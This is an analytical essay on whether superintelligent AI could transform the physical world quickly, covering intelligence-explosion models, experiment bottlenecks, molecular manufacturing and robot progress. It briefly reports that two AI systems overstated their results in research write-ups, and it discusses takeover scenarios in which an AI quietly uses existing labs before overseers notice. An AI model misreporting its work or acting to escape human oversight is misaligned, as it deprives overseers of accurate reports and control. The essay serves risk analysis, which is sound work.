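Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would probably have aims that conflict with human survival. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open, one of which is whether such an AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. That depends a good deal on how quickly it could act. The case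 for sudden physical change has four premises:

1. AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years.
2. An AI that capable needs few experiments, because it learns much more than people do from each one and from existing data.
3. Some physical technology works far faster than factories and building sites.
4. The AI can start using that technology with equipment that already exists.

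We can't test this view with growth figures, but we can examine its premises one at a time. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 24% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares would put that chance much higher, partly because they think many different technologies could satisfy the third premise.

### From automated research to superintelligence

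The first premise used to be more extreme. *Foom & Doom 1* describes scenarios common a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds an AI that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Today's leading systems need large data centres, so most recent work examines whether AI systems that took over AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability, by improving the software that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

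Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a jump comes from evolution. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a fairly small number of genes, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. He infers that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every version of their AI useful and sell it. This is a good reason to expect valuable intermediate systems, many of which already exist, but it doesn't show how long the last stage would take.

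The most prominent recent estimate is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from the point where AI does all AI research. If doubling the total research effort on AI software makes the software more than twice as efficient, the same chips can run more than twice as many automated researchers, and the next doubling takes less time. If the software becomes less than twice as efficient, progress slows down. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research, in which each doubling of effort produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. At those rates, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years.

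Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less sure that the process would sustain itself. In his model, AI has to learn to do more of the research tasks and also do more research with each chip. If AI only learns more tasks, the company has to spread its chips thinly across them. If it only does more with each chip, the tasks that still need people slow the research down. Each doubling of research effort has to produce more than one doubling on both measures. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for research per chip, where the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

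Both estimates leave out the computing power researchers need to test ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest, and that a shortage therefore might not slow an explosion until its late stages.

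The time each round of improvement takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time and shows that AI ability can't shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take no more than six months, however many there are. If every generation takes three months, there are eight in two years. Training a leading model can now take three months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model without starting again. A fixed generation time would still allow enormous gains. If each generation were ten times as capable as the last, by some suitable measure, eight generations would bring a hundred-million-fold increase.

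### What automated researchers can do now

These models describe what would happen if AI could do the research, but in tests in 2026 it could not yet do all of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI asked AI systems to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The systems had not seen the paper and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still fell short.

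Narayanan's team ran a similar test, which he described in *What will be left for us to work on?*. They gave agents a few thousand dollars and research questions from papers not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

Agents do better on shorter and more clearly defined work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The entrepreneur and author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data like these fall well short of the forecasts used to predict a fast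 takeoff, and that the gap is growing. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running more agents in parallel mostly helps solve problems faster and helps much less with solving harder ones.

An experiment by Anthropic had a very different outcome. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

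A clear score probably helped, because the agents could see at once whether an idea worked. It can't be the whole explanation, since the systems in Epoch's test could measure their results too. They may have failed because the human method was less like the methods they had learned. One invented method is a small sample, though, and success on the shorter tasks roughly doubled in seven months. This evidence makes a tenfold speed-up within a few years a serious possibility, but it gives much less support to superintelligence within days of some breakthrough.

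### How far thinking can replace experiments

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because someone has to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book. They accept that minds that think a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a shopping trip, where travelling faster doesn't shorten the hour spent in the shop.

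Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science the arithmetic behind Narayanan's estimate for software projects. If AI makes a share f of the work S times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, then:

overall speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, guesses that about 90% of the difficulty in pure mathematics is intellectual, so AI could make the field progress ten times as fast. He guesses 30% for commercial aviation. Even an AI that did the intellectual part instantly would make progress there only 1.4 times as fast, because engineers would still need to build prototypes, fly them for thousands of hours and replace very expensive fleets.

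AI has already produced dramatic results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), which amounts to roughly a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent. A computer then checked the proof.

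There is a dispute over how much of the idea was new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which doesn't need the outside force. Neither proof required anyone to measure a real fluid. Mathematics is the field where the second premise is easiest to satisfy, so success there is weak evidence about chemistry or biology.

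Yudkowsky and Soares think the shopping comparison is too pessimistic for those fields too, because an intelligent researcher can shorten the slow part. Old observations sometimes already contain the answer, and many quick, unreliable tests can sometimes replace a slow, reliable one. A researcher who can untangle complicated data can also study several things in one experiment, or design a device that works whichever remaining theory is true. Engineers already work differently when testing is expensive. They release unfinished software and fix it later, but they work on a space probe until they are confident in it, and they fit it with instruments for experiments nobody has thought of yet.

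Their main historical example is Einstein, whose general theory of relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested its prediction about the bending of starlight at the eclipse of 1919. In 1911, working from an incomplete theory, Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending. He corrected the error in 1915 by further thought, without any eclipse measurement, which supports their view. But anyone who had built something that relied on the 1911 figure would have been badly wrong. Einstein also had decades of precise observations of Mercury to check his theory against, whereas a researcher working on an unfamiliar material may have nothing comparable.

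Their other example, the Human Genome Project, is a better example of speeding up experiments than of doing without them. Scientists mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using improved methods and equipment. Even so, the project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen.

Stored data can also take a great deal of slow work to produce. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein in seconds, where a doctoral student might once have needed years. Duraisamy estimates that the measurements AlphaFold learned from took about 100,000 years of doctoral work to collect. A superintelligence would have all such records, so it could move quickly in areas that people have measured extensively, but its advantage would be smaller where data are scarce.

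There is some direct evidence that AI can use fewer experiments. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, asked an agent to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. Its staff had used more than 200,000 hours of chip time to find a mixture that scored 58.8%. The agent reached 62.8% with 11,000 hours, about a twentieth as many. However, the agent started from what the staff had already learned, so the 11,000 hours don't include all the work behind its result.

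Many scientists who work with today's AI report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck moves to testing and checking as the earlier stages of research get easier.

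This is what Duraisamy's formula predicts, and it is evidence against present systems transforming laboratory science quickly. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a long list of untested hypotheses can mean that the AI is good at proposing ideas but poor at ruling them out. A much better thinker might produce a shorter list, with the right answer near the top.

### Clinical trials and chaotic systems

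Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks what limits the benefit of additional intelligence and names five things:

- Cells, animals, machines and people act at their own speeds.
- Some questions need data that nobody has.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws and habits restrict what people will do or allow.
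- The laws of physics forbid some things altogether.

Amodei thinks these limits would strongly restrict what intelligence could do at first, and that it would gradually get round many of them but never all. He guesses that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is far slower than Yudkowsky's scenario, but people could no longer assume that medicine changes slowly.

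Clinical trials are the usual example of a delay that thinking can't remove. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan observes that they often take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients, so a company can't cure cancer inside a data centre. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. A drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. But doctors can't observe in one year a harm that takes five years to appear. An AI could avoid that wait only if it could predict the harm from what biologists already know.

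These trials also exist to protect patients, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that doesn't care about patients and would not apply for a licence. So the time trials take is good evidence that cures will arrive slowly, but it gives little reason to think that an AI with its own aims would have to wait.

Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit, because small errors in them grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days. Narayanan says that no superintelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on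 them.

Nobody can predict the path of every swirl of turbulent air behind an aircraft wing, but aircraft fly safely because engineers design for average forces and leave a margin. People who want a particular result can often choose methods that avoid the unpredictable part. Chaos therefore limits an AI that has to forecast elections or wars much more than one that can choose what to build. But engineers still have to find out which designs are robust, and for turbulent flow they have usually needed wind tunnels or very large simulations. In Duraisamy's field, researchers don't always agree on what would count as progress, which makes it hard to train an AI to achieve it.

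### Cells as small factories

If factories take a year or more to double, a superintelligence that depended on them would have to wait for them. The third premise is that something much faster is possible. Algae are a better precedent than rats because they use sunlight to build their own complex molecules from air, water and dissolved minerals. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. A gram of anything that doubled every day would weigh about a million tonnes after forty days, though real algae run out of light or nutrients long before that.

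Every living cell also contains general-purpose molecular machines called ribosomes. A ribosome reads genetic instructions and joins small molecules called amino acids into whatever protein the instructions specify. The same basic machine builds the proteins of porcupines and bacteria. Proteins can then help make other materials, such as bone and wood.

The engineer Eric Drexler turned this observation into a research programme. He argued in a 1981 paper that proteins already do the work of machine parts. In Contrary Research's summary of the paper, muscle proteins pull, collagen acts as a cable, and enzymes hold other molecules in place like clamps. His book *Engines of Creation* presented protein engineering as a first step towards building with molecules in general. His technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), examined what later steps might make possible.

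Drexler's central idea is mechanosynthesis, building things by moving reactive molecules to chosen positions so that they bond there. Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and relies on them to collide in the right way. A ribosome has more control, but it can only join amino acids in a chain. A machine that could place a wider range of molecules might build stiff parts from materials like diamond, and eventually build copies of itself. Drexler calculated that such systems could double in about an hour.

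Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why engineered machines might outdo cells. First, the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Second, evolution had to reach every design through small changes that were each useful, whereas an engineer can change many parts at once. For example, freely rotating wheels are simple and useful, but as far as anyone knows they evolved only three times, all in molecular machines.

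They also point out that calculations from physics have sometimes predicted technology well. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the books in the world could fit into a speck about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The storage element of a modern memory card is about five times as wide and holds about a fifty-seventh as much information. Feynman was right that storage could shrink enormously, as DNA had already shown. But getting this close to his estimate took more than sixty years and a worldwide chip industry. AI could shorten that to months only if thinking took up most of those sixty years.

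### The objections of chemists and physicists

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made the best-known objections to molecular manufacturing in 2001. A chemical reaction involves many atoms close together, and a machine that controlled all of them would need more fingers than could fit in the space. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom being moved might stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring the right molecules together in the right position, where they react through ordinary chemistry, without controlling every nearby atom.

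Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make only the kinds of material that living things make, which don't include steel or silicon chips. This objection is stronger, because Drexler's most powerful machines would have to work without water and use chemistry that no organism uses. Cells are small machines that copy themselves quickly, but that doesn't prove machines made of diamond could do the same.

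The physicist Richard Jones raised a related problem in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of molecules, heat constantly shakes everything and surfaces stick together. Proteins are floppy and depend on this motion to work, so their softness may be an advantage and not just a limitation of evolution. Rigid gears and bearings would have to resist the same forces. In 2006, a panel of the US National Academies found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient manufacturing with such machines might become, and called for experiments.

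Physicists can move single atoms. In 2003, a team in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place, without heat or an electric current. But a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and placing one every second would take more than a million billion years. Molecular manufacturing would be useful only with enormous numbers of machines working at once, so it needs machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such a machine in the more than thirty years since *Nanosystems* was published.

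Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the first version of a complex new design will almost certainly run into problems. They reply that engineers need only one design that works, and that many failed flying machines did not show flight was impossible. Proteins could help make the first tools, which could then make better ones. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work all this out, because they think it mostly requires thought and don't expect testing to take very long.

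The argument from biology is good evidence for fast copying in water with the materials that cells use, but it gives less support as the proposed machines become less like cells. Adding metal wires or computer chips to a self-copying machine gives it new abilities, but the machine then needs ores and purification as well as air and sunlight, and it starts to resemble the factories it was meant to replace. A fast physical route of some kind probably exists, but it is much less certain that it could produce power stations and computers rather than just large amounts of algae.

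### Starting with existing equipment

The fourth premise is that an AI with no body or laboratory at first could get started by working with existing laboratories and factories, or with the people who run them. Laboratories already make molecules and run experiments for paying clients, and factories already produce robots and instruments. During this period the AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and deliveries, and they might notice what it was doing and stop it.

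How long the period lasted would depend mainly on how many experiments had to follow one another. If a round of laboratory work took a week, including delivery, an AI that needed five rounds to produce a working device would have one in just over a month. A hundred rounds would take nearly two years. Running ten thousand experiments in parallel would help only if the AI already knew which ten thousand to run, and some choices have to wait for earlier results. People who doubt the scenario think that existing data don't contain the necessary facts about new molecular machines, just as physicists could not learn how matter behaves at very high energies until they had built accelerators.

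Yudkowsky and Soares say their wider case doesn't need molecular manufacturing, and the takeover scenario in their book leaves it out. They think a superintelligence would win by more ordinary means. They may be right, but without a fast physical technology, the sudden change could be an AI taking control of the world while roads and buildings stayed much as they were.

### Why the need for experiments matters most

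Most of the disagreement comes from the second premise, because the answers to the other three depend on it. If AI research needs ever larger experiments, superintelligence arrives more slowly. Living cells show that some fast physical technology is possible, so the main dispute about molecular manufacturing is how much trial and error it would take. The amount of trial and error also largely determines whether an AI could begin quietly with existing laboratories or would need years of visible work in new ones.

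*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* disagrees with Yudkowsky and argues that intelligence itself depends on slow steps. It argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, which comes only from slow contact with the real world, one event after another. If so, an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would become superhuman at AI research and mathematics but not at running a company or a chemical plant. The evidence from 2026 fits this reasonably well, since the most spectacular results came in fields where a computer can check the answer. It also fits Yudkowsky's view, because nobody has yet built the kind of mind he describes.

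We could learn more by counting how many successive rounds of experiments AI systems and human teams each need to solve the same new problem in chemistry or materials science. Hugging Face's agent used about a twentieth of the chip time that people had used, although the task was digital and the agent had their results to build on. If AI could cut the rounds in physical research by the same factor, forty years of successive experiments would take two. That would be much slower than Yudkowsky expects, but it would leave governments less time to respond than Binder's first doubling of energy output would.

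## How hard physical work still is for machines

Binder's figures measure time from full automation, and the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would at first rely on people for physical work. How long the physical buffer lasts therefore depends a good deal on when machines can do embodied tasks, which require a body or machine to act on physical objects. If machines can do these tasks soon after they can do office work, little of the buffer will remain except construction time and queues. If it takes decades longer, the need for electricians and machinists will hold everything else back.

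In 2026 there was a wide gap between what AI could do in mathematics and what robots could do in a home. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. That month Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, announced its most advanced model so far. Robots running it failed 44% of their attempts to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds.

### Moravec's paradox

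The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Roboticists now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolution. Natural selection has been refining animals' ability to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. On this account, people find algebra hard because they are bad at it, and find picking up a cup easy because their brains do an enormous amount of processing unconsciously.

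How long ago a skill evolved is a poor guide to whether machines can learn it, though. Sight evolved long before the human hand, yet software now labels photographs very well. Engineers achieved this by training neural networks on millions of labelled pictures, and nobody has a comparable collection of data for manual work.

Handling objects poses a separate difficulty for robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of fourteen robot tasks for Epoch AI, points out that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Once the gripper touches something, a small difference in friction or angle changes what happens next. Cloth and cables are even harder to handle because they can bend into countless shapes.

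Mistakes are also harder to fix in physical work than in writing, because a chatbot can replace a bad paragraph but a cook can't restore burnt onions. They slow down learning too, since a robot that practises in a real kitchen needs someone to clean up after each failure. The makers of self-driving cars had the same problem.

### How robots learn

The leading companies now train robots much as they train language models. They train a neural network on a large, varied body of data, then fine-tune it on examples of a particular job. The finished model takes in camera images and an instruction, and sends commands to the motors. The data come from human operators, video of people, and simulation.

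An operator may control the robot through a virtual-reality headset, or move one robot by hand while a second copies it. Operators repeat an activity of ten to thirty seconds hundreds of times, and the network learns to imitate them. This is slow and expensive. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. When the laces started out messy, it succeeded only 40% of the time, even with 3,000 demonstrations. People can collect such data faster without a robot. *RDT2*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded in real surroundings with a hand-held device.

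Video of people doing chores is far cheaper than robot data, but it doesn't record the forces they apply, and a robot's hand differs from theirs. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from such video alone. Learning to handle objects this way is harder. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops robot models, found that its models represented human and robot examples quite differently until it trained them on a large and varied set of robot data, after which the representations were much more similar. Video may therefore be most useful to companies that already have a lot of robot data.

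Robots can practise moving in simulation, where they can fall any number of times without breaking anything. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a walking and balance controller that the company trained entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 simultaneous environments and over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement as a model. Skills for moving around transfer from simulation to real robots more reliably than skills for handling objects, because the simulator has fewer contact forces to get right.

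### The dispute over data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robotics has a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly that long to read all the text used to train a large language model, and robots have no comparable body of training data. He favors using conventional engineering to build robots that are good enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work.

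Figure is trying to close the gap by paying people to film themselves. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, its app receives half an hour of video every second, or 4.9 years of human activity a day. At that rate, Figure would need 56 years to collect 100,000 years of video. But it says it is on the way to a hundredfold increase, which would cut the time to less than seven months, and that it will spend over $1 billion on data and computing within twelve months. Collecting enough video therefore looks like a problem that money can solve, provided that video of people is the right kind of data.

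Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by learning from videos of human hands. In September 2025 he wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text, but argues that in each case engineers could build on formats already developed to send sounds, pictures or words to people far away. Those formats preserve what a human listener, viewer or reader needs. Nobody has developed a way to record touch and play it back, so video of hands leaves out much of what the hands are doing.

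People rely on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long.

But she did light it. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers, so the experiment doesn't perfectly model a robot that has only cameras. Still, it suggests that poor touch may slow a worker down without making the work impossible, and a slow machine can be worth having. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for twenty hours a day does as much as a person does in five hours.

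The history of language models also weakens Brooks's case. He recalls that researchers, himself included, did not expect a machine to master language without any experience of the world. They were wrong, so it may also be wrong to assume that video can't be enough to teach robots to use their hands.

Developers of robot models often see the main difficulty as generalisation, which means doing even a simple job correctly in a new place or with new objects. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls it the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, and Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, calls it the "holy grail". If they are right, collecting more video from more homes is a sensible remedy, but it is a poor one if touch is what robots lack.

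Both sides have money at stake, since Figure sells humanoids and Brooks's company, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, competes for the same investors. Looking at particular tasks is more useful. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed fifteen that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off their own hand. Physical Intelligence tried tasks from the list and succeeded about 52% of the time on average, usually with less than nine hours of practice data per task. One robot turned a key in a lock, which Holson considers extremely hard without a sense of force.

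This happened within months of Brooks's essay, and it counts against his view that current methods can't learn such things at all. But the robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so Rivière and Denain suspect it had learned that particular lock.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's September trial is the best evidence so far that training on human behaviour helps robots to generalise. The company rented thirty homes around San Francisco where it had collected no data, and tested its Helix 2.5 model on three jobs. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that engineers fine-tuned the model for each job on data from other places, then left it unchanged in all thirty homes. They had set aside the toys, towels and bedding used in the tests, so they were new to the robot.

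An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. It had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners lay within an inch of one another. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth. An attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety.

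To isolate the effect of the videos, Figure trained two versions of the model on the same examples of the jobs. One started from random settings and succeeded 9% of the time in blind evaluations. The other had already learned from Index, Figure's collection of human behaviour, and succeeded 56% of the time. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the better version succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, which is enough to rule out luck.

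Figure ran the trial itself and chose the jobs, the homes and the time limits. But the rules were stricter than those of most robot demonstrations, which are usually short, edited films. Comparing the two versions is also more informative than the 56% result, because easy homes would have helped both.

The robot is more skilful than its success rate suggests, because it has to finish the whole job to succeed. Suppose it tidied 14 equally difficult toys with its overall success rate of 56%. It would then have handled about 96% of the toys correctly, compared with 84% for the version without pretraining. To finish the job 95% of the time, it would need to get 99.6% of the toys right. Pretraining would have cut the errors per toy to a quarter, and reaching 95% would require cutting the remaining errors to about a tenth.

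More data may achieve some of this. Figure trained four models on increasing shares of Index, the largest eight times the smallest, and found that each doubling of the data made the model predictably better at forecasting recorded actions. Before the run with the most data, Figure predicted its result from the smaller runs and was almost exactly right. Language models improved along similar curves for years. But these curves measure error in predicting movements, and Figure has not published one that links this error to the number of beds a robot can make.

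The trial provides little evidence about touch. Holson gives towels as an example of a job that doesn't need it, since the robot can pinch, pull and see whether it has hold of the cloth, and an error of a centimetre or more doesn't matter. Brooks could therefore accept all the results from the thirty homes and still expect the same robot to fail at wiring a socket.

### What robots can do outside the demonstration

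Rivière and Denain sorted their fourteen tasks in February 2026, based on companies' results, research papers, actual deployments and conversations with roboticists. They didn't test the robots themselves.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In regular commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; inspecting things underwater |
| Limited use in real settings | Delivering food; carrying people through buildings |
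| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severe limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Only fragments shown | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Helix 2.5 came later and strengthens the evidence on laundry and tidying, but it adds none on the harder tasks. Handling cables and assembling furniture are more relevant to an industrial explosion, because they resemble the daily work of electricians, fitters and machine builders.

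The commercial successes come from settings where the surroundings or the task vary little. Warehouses can arrange everything around the robot, and the robots that pick items there succeed more than 99% of the time, according to the roboticists. DYNA Robotics reports that its machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months and that 99% passed inspection, though towels for a commercial laundry are all much alike. At the Chinese battery maker CATL, humanoid robots repeat one operation on one product, plugging connectors on floppy cables into battery packs, and the company claims 99% reliability at human speed. The result still shows that robots can handle flexible cables when the surroundings stay the same.

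In a 2025 trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to Market Business News, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Over the ten-month pilot, that averages less than 30 hours a week, which is less than a full-time employee works. BMW also put up extra safety barriers and partitions.

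Brooks explains that such barriers are necessary because today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls, its legs can swing with great force. A robot twice as tall as another has roughly eight times the mass, so the safety of small robots at exhibitions is little evidence that full-size ones are safe. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

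Companies that sell household robots still use people for some of the work. The company 1X is taking orders for a household humanoid that costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and owners can book a remote human expert for jobs the robot can't yet do. Humanoids in professional use often need a human operator too, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*.

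### Whether AGI would bring capable robots

Binder thinks robots are clumsy today mostly because AI isn't good enough yet. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects will move and the ability to learn on the job, and some also require real-time control. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would have all these skills, so it could also operate a machine.

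He thinks capable machines stayed rare because they lacked a cheap and competent controller, not because of the machines themselves. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. He also mentions amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. This is a good reply to Brooks, although the cable does let the wearer feel some of the force at the shoulder.

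Teleoperation is a direct test of the claim about hardware. If a skilled person can't do a job through a robot, a better AI may not manage it either. Holson writes that the operator of an ordinary teleoperated robot feels no force at the wrists, can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and gets a precision of one to three centimetres. Surgical robots are far more precise, but they cost many times the $30,000 that Binder allows for a robot. So hardware still seems to be an obstacle for cheap general-purpose robots doing fiddly work. It is much less of an obstacle in a new factory, where engineers can replace the hand with a tool made for the job.

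The claim about the mind is partly true by definition. Flying a drone and driving a crane from a control room are remote jobs, so an AI that can do them can run some machines. But such an AI may not arrive soon after one that can do mathematics, programming and most office work. In 2026, AI was excellent at some of those tasks, while the best household robots failed nearly half the time. If physical skills continue to lag, companies could have AI that transforms research and office work some years before they have AI that meets Binder's definition of AGI.

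An AI that was very good at research could shorten those years. It could design touch sensors, write better simulators and look for training methods that need fewer demonstrations. But nobody has yet measured how much research by AI speeds up robotics.

### From thousands of robots to millions

Sudden physical change would still require large numbers of capable robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts five million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, a rate that would double the number in about eight years. The federation expects factory installations to grow by only about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Most existing robots repeat a fixed routine, so the total mostly measures an older kind of automation, but the forecast shows that the industry doesn't expect very rapid growth this decade.

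Sales of humanoids are growing much faster, though from a tiny base, and estimates vary. The federation's first count found 7,000 sold in 2025, including only full-size machines for professional use (The Business Times, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*). Smart Analytics Global, a research firm that counts more widely, recorded 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expects about 60,000 for the year, nearly three times as many as in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Bank of America forecasts 90,000.

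If the 60,000 figure is right and humanoid shipments kept tripling every year, they would pass 20 million a year after a little over five years, around 2031 or 2032. If they doubled every year, it would take between eight and nine years. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million by 2030 implies slightly less than a doubling each year. If shipments doubled every two years, as those of solar panels and smartphones once did, it would take about seventeen years.

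Twenty million robots a year is a large number, but carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and Binder notes that a humanoid needs much the same kinds of parts as a car. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions a year within a few years of AGI.

The amount of work these robots would do depends on their speed. Binder assumes that each would replace four full-time employees, so one year's production would match some 80 million workers, about half as many as the United States employs. But Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. At a quarter of human speed, each robot would replace one employee, and one year's production would match only 20 million workers.

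Slowness alone wouldn't stop firms from buying robots. At a quarter of human speed, Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six months instead of six weeks. Figure's current robot, which costs around $130,000, would take two years. These estimates assume that nobody has to supervise the robots. If one person supervises four robots that each work at quarter speed, the firm pays that person's wages to get one person's work done, so the robots save it no money.

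The forecasts therefore depend on robots becoming more reliable than they are now. Carmakers have only a handful or a few dozen humanoids in their plants, and many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect training data. Such buyers could sustain a rapid rise in shipments for a while, so the rise would be weak evidence that robots had become useful.

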